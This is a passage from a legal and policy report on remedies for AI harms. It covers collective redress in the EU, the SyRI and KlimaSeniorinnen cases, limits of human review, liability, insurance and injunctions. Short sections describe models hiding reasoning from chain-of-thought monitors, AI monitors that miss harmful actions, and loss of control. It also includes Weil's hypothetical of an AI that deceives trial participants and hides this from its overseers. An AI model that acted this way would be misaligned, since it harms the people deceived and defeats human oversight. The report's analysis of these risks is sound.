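Redress is more complicated, because each member state decides whether consumers must opt in to a case or are included unless they opt out. Suppose opting in takes six minutes of a user's time, which she values at €5. That is far less than the €50 an individual claim would cost her, but more than the €2 she could get back. If 1% of users join anyway, the claim is worth €200,000 instead of €20 million, and few organisations would risk an expensive lawsuit for it. An opt-out system avoids this, especially if the company can credit each account directly.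 But people who live outside the member state where the case is heard must always opt in, so an opt-out system automatically includes only some users of a service sold across Europe.

It is unclear how far an opt-out claim for compensation can rest on a breach of the GDPR, because the GDPR's preamble requires people to authorise compensation claims made on their behalf. A claim under ordinary consumer law would avoid that question.

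The directive offers some help with hidden harms. Once an organisation has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the business to disclose more. If the organisation wins, the business must generally inform the consumers concerned at its own expense, so the tenant might learn about the answers other people received. But somebody has to suspect a problem first. The organisation must also identify a listed law that the business has broken, and giving worse answers to people who write badly is unfair but not obviously illegal.

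Many people in this report's examples would fall outside the directive. It protects people only when they act outside their trade or profession, so the bookkeeper probably does not qualify when she applies for a job, and Uber's drivers would not have qualified either. Voters who receive a slanted account of a referendum from a chatbot are consumers, but the main harm is to the vote, which is not a consumer interest.

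The directive could help future victims because it covers infringements that "may harm" consumers as well as those that already have. If a model provider neglected a safety duty under the AI Act, an organisation could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. It would have to persuade the court that the neglect threatened people as consumers, and not only as members of the public. It would also need an existing safety duty to enforce, because an injunction under the directive can stop only conduct that the law already forbids.

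Member states do not have to send the Commission their first figures on these cases until June 2027, so it is too early to judge how often organisations use the directive or what they achieve with it.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch case shows that organisations can successfully challenge an automated system without identifying anyone it wrongly accused. The Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") to search combined data from several public bodies for possible benefit, tax and labour fraud. It applied the system to particular neighbourhoods, most of them poor. When a resident's data matched a secret risk model, SyRI generated a report that officials could use to open an investigation. The law did not require them to tell the resident about the report.

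A group of civil-society organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state. Dutch law lets foundations and associations sue to protect similar interests of other people. The environmental foundation Urgenda had used the same rule to challenge the government's climate policy.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had declined to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. They did not need to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

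Secrecy normally favours whoever runs a system, because claimants cannot prove what it did to them. In the SyRI case it helped the claimants, because the state had to justify the intrusion and could not do so without showing how SyRI worked. Residents did not need to discover that SyRI had flagged them, or to have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile. The ruling also made the legislation unenforceable against anyone, which no number of individual reviews could have done.

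This would be hard to repeat against a company that provides a general-purpose model. The organisations knew about SyRI because there was legislation on it, whereas a company can change how its model answers badly written questions without telling anyone. The Convention also binds states, not private companies, so a company would not have had to justify itself to the court in the same way. Although the judgment benefited society as a whole, it rested on the privacy of the people whose data SyRI used, and an argument based only on the quality of public debate would not have had that basis.

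### Standing in *KlimaSeniorinnen*

Climate change raises similar difficulties on a larger scale, because it affects everyone, its causes are spread across the world, and many of its victims are not yet alive. The leading European case on who may sue over it is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. An association of older Swiss women brought the case with four of its members, arguing that heatwaves put women of their age at particular risk and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change.

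The court normally hears cases only from victims, meaning people whom the alleged violation affects personally. It does not accept an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest. Since climate change affects everybody to some degree, a loose definition of "victim" would have let everybody sue. The judges therefore required individuals to show that they were particularly intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and urgently needed protection, and none of the four women did.

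The association could sue nonetheless. To have standing, an association must be lawfully established, must have the purpose of defending human rights against climate threats, and must be qualified and representative enough to act for its members or other affected people (Verfassungsblog, 2026). It does not have to show that any of them would individually count as a victim. The court found that Switzerland had violated the Convention by failing to protect people adequately from climate change, and also because its courts had not engaged seriously with the association's case.

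Under the judgment, an association could complain about a harm that none of its members could complain about alone. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes the opening for associations but argues that the judgment effectively excludes individuals. For harms with no identifiable claimant, the arrangement is still useful because it lets a court consider damage to something everyone shares. The judges noted that collective action may be one of the only ways to represent people who will bear the burden later.

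There are good reasons not to expect the same treatment for AI. The judges designed their rule for climate change, where they could rely on an extensive scientific consensus about causes and effects. Experts disagree far more about how likely a frontier model is to cause a disaster. The court has also declined to apply the rule to other environmental harm. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* describes a January 2025 judgment on decades of illegal waste dumping in an Italian region of about 2.9 million people. The court accepted the complaints of individuals but rejected those of associations.

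According to Verfassungsblog, a later judgment, *Greenpeace Nordic*, takes a more flexible approach to the conditions for associations. This could matter if the court extended the rule to AI, because many organisations that campaign on AI safety have staff and donors but no members. Even then, they could bring a case only against a state for failing to protect people from frontier AI, not against the company that built the model.

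Smuha would rather borrow from environmental legislation than wait for human rights courts. Her model is the Aarhus Convention, which lets the public obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge them in court without showing individual harm. She proposes similar rights over AI, including a right for any member of society to challenge a public authority that introduces a system without a proper impact assessment. She also suggests exploring whether these rights could be used against private companies whose systems significantly affect society.

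Of these options, Smuha's proposal comes closest to covering damage to public debate, because a claimant would not need to have lost anything. The AI Act has since moved a little in this direction. Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 draft for giving citizens and civil society no right to complain to the authorities, and the final version lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement do so. But a complaint, like a lawsuit under her proposal, has to allege that somebody broke a rule. If no law requires a provider to assess its model's effects on public debate, failing to assess them is not an infringement that anyone can complain about.

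## What a human reviewer can and cannot check

If someone discovers that an AI system has treated her badly and the responsible organisation agrees to look again, a person still has to judge the case. General-purpose models produce far more output than people could read, but reviewing only what people contest is a much smaller task. The harder problem is that reviewers may not be able to tell when a model is wrong.

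### Review on request and review of everything

A right to human review requires an organisation to review only the cases that people contest. Some regulators want human review to go further. The Hamburg Commissioner, for example, thinks an organisation's decisions fall outside Article 22 only if a human assesses each case.

Reviewing outputs only when people contest them would take far fewer reviewers than checking every output. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that each receives ten outputs a week, or 12 billion in total. If people contested one output in 10,000 and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers working 40 hours each. Spending one minute on every output would take 200 million hours a week, or about five million reviewers. At €60,000 a year per reviewer, review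 on request would cost €300 million a year, and review of every output would cost €300 billion.

The number of users is the only reported figure in this calculation, but ten minutes is a reasonable guess for a simple file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment on cases in which a court may rule for one side because the other never responded. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on such a case, and the experiment allowed its less experienced participants ten. At four minutes per review, the company would need 2,000 people. A dispute about an AI agent that took thirty steps might take an hour to review, and if every review took that long, the company would need 30,000.

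The share of outputs that people contest is the least certain figure. If people contested one output in 100, ten-minute reviews would require 500,000 reviewers, and AI agents that write complaints for their users could raise that share. But most of a chatbot's answers are not decisions about anyone, and a bank or employer that uses the model to refuse people has to review those refusals itself. Volume alone therefore does not make review on request impractical.

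Reviewing on request also makes each reviewer's job easier. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, someone who checks everything has to read 999 sound outputs to find it and will probably stop concentrating. Someone who reviews only complaints might find a mistake in a third of them, and the claimant has usually pointed to it.

These advantages disappear if the organisation employs too few reviewers. In the default judgment experiment, the website marked a legal requirement as satisfied if the participant ran out of time before deciding. An employer that let a refusal stand whenever its reviewer ran out of time would not be providing a real review.

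### Green's survey of oversight policies

The evidence on reviewers' competence is less encouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk assessment tools used in criminal justice and child protection.

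Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, and twelve of those give people a right to human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials must remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

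People also reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, so their freedom to override the algorithm introduced bias.

The usual remedies have not worked well. In the studies Green reviewed, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it. Green thinks the task itself is a deeper problem. Organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making their own predictions.

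Green criticises review on request in particular because people must seek it after a decision has already harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or the means to do so. This criticism is fair, and the missing claimants described in the previous section support it. Green also expects that human intervention will seldom improve the decision, because people override algorithms badly. This argument is less secure, because much of the research concerns people who see an algorithm's advice while making the original decision. Someone who reviews a complaint also has the claimant's account, and perhaps documents that the software never received. An Uber employee who looked at a blocked driver's trips would have known more than the fraud warning showed.

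Green's article also gives a counter-example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that the staff overrode many of its errors. People can therefore correct an algorithm's mistakes, but a law cannot assume that they will.

### Experiments on checking AI advice

Automation bias persists with newer AI tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

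Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check suggestions they believe come from an AI system. They recruited 2,784 people online, and each person checked ten suggested greenhouse gas figures, each against a table from a company report. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, modelling the mistakes on those of a language model. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

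Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. They caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that took the figure from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

If the same pattern holds for reviews of decisions, the nurse who lost a flat viewing has a good chance of a successful review, because a reviewer can easily see that the unpaid debts belong to someone else with her name. The bookkeeper's chances are worse if the model marked her down for the years she spent caring for children. Her score of 54 looks like any other score, and the reviewer would have to work out that the model had applied a bad criterion.

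The researchers also required half the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group accepted more wrong suggestions, but its overall accuracy was no worse because it also rejected fewer correct ones. Green reports that Allegheny County also makes overrides more work, requiring staff to justify them in writing and get a supervisor's approval. If a reviewer must write a page to reverse a refusal but only click a button to uphold it, some unjust refusals will probably survive. Requiring reasons for both outcomes would remove this incentive to uphold refusals.

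A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though the sum was small. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot separate the mistakes caused by the AI label from those caused by the difficulty of the task. The participants spent only about a minute on each table, and nobody had complained to them about a result.

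*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by European Commission researchers with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay.

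About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. But even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. A discriminatory system can therefore shift the results even when its overseers ignore many of its recommendations.

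The Commission published the full report on the experiment in January 2025. Its announcement, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The experiment's task, choosing between two short profiles, is much simpler than hiring someone, but a right to human review often relies on the same kind of employee.

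In other experiments people followed AI much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

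Reviewers could make a preliminary judgement before they see the AI's suggestion, which Green lists among the more promising ideas. This suits review on request well, because there are few enough cases to judge each one afresh. The employer could give a recruiter the bookkeeper's application without the score of 54. The recruiter might still guess that the software had rejected the bookkeeper, because her file had been sent for review. Mixing in some applications that nobody had contested would make this harder to guess.

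### Huq's alternative to a human decision

If people are often poor at correcting algorithms, it may be better to demand a good algorithm than a human. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2020, considers four possible justifications for a right to have a human decide:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving and receiving reasons.
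- A machine might fail to reason properly or to treat someone as an individual.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He also argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem, because people design and train the software. In his view, the dispute is about when humans take part rather than whether they do.

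He instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A score is well calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the outcomes occur. If a credit agency gives each of 100 borrowers a 20% risk of default, about 20 should default. If only five do, the score overstates the group's risk. Correcting it would help every later applicant with a similar file, whereas reversing a single refusal helps only one applicant.

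Insisting on human judgement may make decisions less accurate, as one of Huq's examples shows. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it in 2018 and went back to relying on people, who found defective pipes far less often.

But good calibration does not protect each individual. Suppose a lender refuses 100 borrowers who each have a 20% risk of default. If the score is accurate, about 80 of them would have repaid. Huq also retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to check. A background check that is right 99% of the time will still be wrong about some people,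 and its overall accuracy rate does not show which ones.

The idea is also hard to apply to much of what general-purpose models do. Huq sees machine decisions as plausible only where governments decide large numbers of cases and enough past data exists to make good predictions. A credit score predicts an event, so a regulator can compare the score with what happened. An AI agent that cancels somebody's home insurance to meet a savings target may give no probability, and there is no obvious record of similar cases to test its choice against.

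A different reply is that review does more than correct mistakes. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it matters whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision, as well as whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgement with AI support. This is close to the idea of human dignity behind Article 22. The bookkeeper has reason to want a person to hear her explain the gap in her career, even if the employer then hires another candidate.

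Review can also make an organisation accountable, because someone has to state its reasons and defend them. But Green warns that human oversight can have the opposite effect. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and later the police chief blamed the investigators' work. The chief and the companies had made the more important choice to use a system known to perform poorly on Black faces. An employer could likewise blame a junior recruiter for approving a refusal its own software produced.

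Dignity and accountability are good reasons to hear people who object to a decision. They are much weaker reasons to have an employee glance at every output, because the people affected would not be heard and the employee would mainly be there to take the blame. A reviewer who hears an objection must still be competent, because listening to someone without understanding her case shows her little respect. Huq's argument is therefore stronger against requiring a human to make every initial decision than against letting people ask a human to reconsider one.

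### One output and a model's general behaviour

A competent reviewer can settle one case and still know very little about how the model tends to behave, including in situations that have not arisen yet. If an agent asks permission before deleting a file, the reviewer cannot tell from that message whether the agent always asks or asked this time only because of how the user phrased the request.

If a model produces 12 billion outputs a week and one in 100,000 gives dangerous advice, that is 120,000 dangerous answers a week. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no dangerous advice. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years' work for one person. Complaints are a biased sample because people contest outputs that they notice and dislike, so a wrong answer that pleases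 the user may never reach a reviewer.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its May 2026 report, separates three tasks: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A human review most resembles an investigation, but it usually covers one person's case and ends when the organisation upholds or reverses the result.

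The other two tasks depend on what AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence includes the system's actions, its outputs and often its chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces as it works on a task. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

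OpenAI's researchers also conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, and how far they can control what the written reasoning contains. Both abilities can make the written reasoning a poorer guide to what a model is doing, and various changes in design and training can increase them. The researchers call these imperfect measures.

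This matters less for the bookkeeper's review than for disputes about the system's own conduct. A recruiter can read her application and decide whether she is qualified without knowing why the model gave her 54. But if the woman whose agent cancelled her insurance asks why it did so, any reasoning recorded in the log might be incomplete or might not reflect what led the agent to cancel.

Providers can also use AI to choose which cases humans see. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The monitor can block an action or refer it to a person. If it referred one output in 10,000, the 5,000 reviewers in the earlier calculation could handle the work, and nobody would need to complain first. But the reviewers would see only what the monitor caught.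 If it missed a harmful action, a human would probably review it only after somebody noticed the damage.

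## Harms that cannot be undone afterwards

Human review corrects a bad decision by replacing it with a better one. If a lender refuses a loan on Monday and a reviewer grants it on Friday, the applicant is roughly where she would have been, four days late. Review can undo the refusal because the lender still has money to lend and the applicant still wants it.

Often the organisation can restore only part of what the person lost. Uber's fine came years late and did not replace the drivers' lost fares, and the nurse could not get the flat because someone else had leased it. In such cases the usual legal remedy is money. Damages can pay for repairs to an uninsured home after a flood, for example.

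Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to attack the computers that run a country's hospitals, and several thousand patients die. Investigators might trace the attack to the provider's decision to release the model without a particular safeguard. A reviewer could declare that decision wrong, and the provider could withdraw the model, although the attackers would keep their copy if the provider had published the weights. Neither step would bring back the patients, and their families' claims might exceed everything the provider owns.

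A reviewer who overturns a decision also relies on the organisation to carry out the new one. After a loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, nobody could carry out a reviewer's decision to switch it off.

The fact that a harm cannot be undone does not by itself mean that the law must intervene beforehand. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, even though the payment would come too late for the victims. Whether that reason is strong enough depends largely on how much the company can lose.

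### Shavell's model of liability

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this affects a company's behaviour before an accident.

Suppose a company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra euro helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm L. Society does best if the company chooses the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

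x + p(x) · L

At the best level of care, one more euro spent on safety would reduce the expected harm by exactly one euro. But the company can never pay more than its assets, W. If it cares only about its expected costs, it therefore minimises:

x + p(x) · min(L, W)

Here min(L, W) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the company can pay for the whole harm, the two formulas are the same. Otherwise, it treats the accident as costing only W. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000.

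Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing €1 trillion, and its provider has assets of €100 billion. A safety measure costing €500 million would cut the probability of the disaster by 0.001. The measure saves society €1 billion in expectation (0.001 × €1 trillion), twice what it costs. But it saves the provider only €100 million (0.001 × €100 billion), so the provider skips it.

The provider would need assets of more than €500 billion before the measure paid for itself. If its assets equal a tenth of the possible harm, it buys only precautions whose value to society is more than ten times their cost. A high stock market value helps less than it might seem, because W is what would be left for the victims after the disaster, when investors would probably expect little further profit from the company.

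The same shortfall affects whether the company goes ahead at all. Shavell describes an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the AI provider expects to earn €5 billion from a model with a 1% chance of causing the €1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is €10 billion, but the provider's expected loss is only €1 billion, so it releases the model.

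These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, and Shavell shows that this can give it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would consider the €500 million measure part of reasonable care, and the chance of disaster without it is 1%. Skipping the measure would expose the provider to an expected payment of €1 billion, which it could avoid entirely by spending €500 million, so it would buy the measure. If the chance of disaster were only 0.2%, the expected payment would be €200 million and the provider would skip the measure. Negligence also works only if courts can decide what reasonable care is, which is difficult when engineers disagree about how to make a frontier model safe.

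Victims may also never sue, perhaps because they cannot discover what harmed them. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* treats this as a second reason liability deters too little. If the provider in the example thought it had only a 50% chance of being sued, the measure would be worth €50 million to it instead of €100 million.

### When safety regulation does better

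The obvious alternative is regulation that orders companies to take precautions. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation on four points. Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to run, because courts have to act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause or could escape being sued for it.

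For a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, the last two points matter a great deal. The cost of supervision matters less than in most industries, since only a few companies build such models. But a regulator's ignorance is a serious problem. The regulator might order a €500 million measure when a €50 million one would have worked as well, or fail to order the measure that mattered.

Shavell concludes that it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. A regulator can require the precautions it knows about, and the threat of liability gives companies a reason to take others that only they know about. He also points out in his 1986 article that, under regulation alone, a company that follows every rule does not have to pay for the risk that remains, so it may still carry on an activity that does more harm than good.

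### Sunstein on irreversible harm

In Shavell's model, the company knows the probability of an accident. With frontier AI, nobody knows that probability with much confidence, though people may learn more by waiting. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a harm might be irreversible and regulators know too little about how likely it is, society should be willing to pay something to keep its options open until they know more.

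The idea resembles a financial option, which gives an investor the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Suppose a new model would bring society €10 billion of benefits if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would cause €100 billion of irreversible harm and no benefits. Releasing it now has an expected value of €4.5 billion (95% of €10 billion, minus 5% of €100 billion). Waiting six months for tests costs €1 billion. If the tests are sure to find any defect, waiting has an expected value of €8.5 billion, which is €4 billion more than releasing the model now.

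If the provider could withdraw a defective model before it did more than €10 billion of damage, releasing it now would be worth €9 billion, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. For the same reason, a lender can often acceptably automate first and correct mistakes afterwards. The right to human review keeps open the option of correcting a decision, but only while the outcome is reversible.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn something from it. In this example, the delay loses more than it saves unless the tests have a better than one in five chance of finding the defect. Sunstein adds that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. Money spent on them is gone, and if the delayed model would have helped find a medicine, some patients may die waiting for it. His argument therefore supports giving up a reasonable amount to keep options open, but not stopping everything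 that might go badly wrong.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe after it has happened. But Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that courts could use punitive damages to charge the company for the risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. A defendant pays punitive damages on top of compensation.

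He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which the court divides among the 100 participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million as well as the $100,000.

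Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for, $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. EP, the "elasticity", is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across compensable harms.

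This addresses the gap in Shavell's model. A provider that expects to pay for the whole catastrophic risk through smaller cases will buy the €500 million measure, because the measure cuts its expected damages by €1 billion. Weil also argues that strict liability would reward companies for discovering new precautions, whereas a negligence rule requires them only to adopt established ones.

American law would have to change considerably first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI company. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages far exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in the clinical trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil replies that state courts can drop the malice requirement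 and that legislatures could also act. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the participants' windfall.

Somebody would still have to establish that the risk was 0.2% rather than 0.02% or 2%. Weil suggests that specialists could test how capable a system is of causing particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. He points out that regulators need similar estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. But under his own formula, the estimate must reflect what a reasonable person could have known when the company trained or released the system. Experts can use the failure to decide which scenarios to examine, but it should not change the probabilities they assign, so the jury has less of an advantage over a regulator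 than it first appears.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that harms correlated with the uninsurable risk may be difficult to find. If the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of visibly hurting anyone, a court would have to award $20 billion when somebody was hurt to make the company expect to pay $2 billion. With a one in a hundred chance, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the company might be judgment proof again. If a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no smaller case for courts to decide.

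Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making catastrophe less likely. For example, a company could train its system never to deceive patients in a clinical trial but leave it prone to deception in other settings. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and says the formula must therefore give heavy weight to elasticity. This correction is right in principle, but elasticity is one of the hardest quantities to estimate.

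Weil acknowledges that his proposal cannot deal with political disinformation, for which courts do not award damages, or with a company that pushes everyone to take less care by publishing a model that helps competitors catch up. He also accepts that it would work poorly if governments took over AI development. His approach is most convincing for companies that expect many lawsuits over moderate harms, and least convincing for a disaster that comes without warning.

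### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require AI companies to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. He was still advocating this in February 2026, according to Harvard's notice of a talk he gave there. A company could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. The requirement would work rather like a licence, except that an insurer would make the decision.

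Insurance brings in someone more cautious than the company, and it makes the company pay for risk from the day of release. But this only works well if insurers can see how careful the company is. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million of assets that is required to buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training than it would without insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about such requirements in general.

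An AI insurer could check whether a company keeps its model weights on secure computers, but would have a much harder time telling whether the company's researchers take strange test results seriously or explain them away.

A trillion-euro loss is also too large for the insurance market. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the maximum possible loss among the standard criteria for an insurable risk, so an insurer will cap its policy. Suppose the provider in the worked example had to buy €20 billion of cover, and the insurer could observe its precautions perfectly. The safety measure would reduce the provider's premium by €20 million and its own expected loss by €100 million, a total of €120 million, which is still far less than the €500 million cost. In California, public policy also prevents companies from insuring against punitive damages, so the two halves of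 Weil's proposal could not be combined there without a change in the law.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an accident. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility beyond that. The paper recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could demand security measures and transparency in return for its support.

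Weil rejects this model because it limits how much companies can lose, and he wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but nobody knows how to make an AI system safe regardless of how capable it becomes. His objection is sound on deterrence, but a government fund may be the only way to compensate the victims of a very large accident, since an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that for the most extreme risks, governments could not pay the damages either.

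Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes the more modest view that compulsory insurance helps society learn about the risks and develop safer designs but does not fully replace regulation. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance against injury much more expensive.

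### Injunctions before harm

A judge can sometimes grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. Someone who disobeys the order can be fined or imprisoned for contempt of court.

In American federal courts, a claimant who wants an injunction before trial must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it. The Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effects of naval sonar on whales, and held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

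Mass death is clearly irreparable, but the claimant must also show that the harm is likely. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand a year is not likely, even if it would kill 100,000 people. A regulator can multiply the probability by the number of deaths and decide that the risk is too high, but a judge who applies the *Winter* test will probably refuse an injunction because the harm is unlikely. English judges have a little more discretion, because in *Hooper v Rogers* (1974) the Court of Appeal declined to set a fixed standard for how probable the future damage must be.

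The claimant must also be personally at risk. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had put in a chokehold sought an injunction against the practice. The Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but not for the injunction, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. A member of the public who fears harm from a frontier model is in a weaker position than Lyons, because the model has never harmed her.

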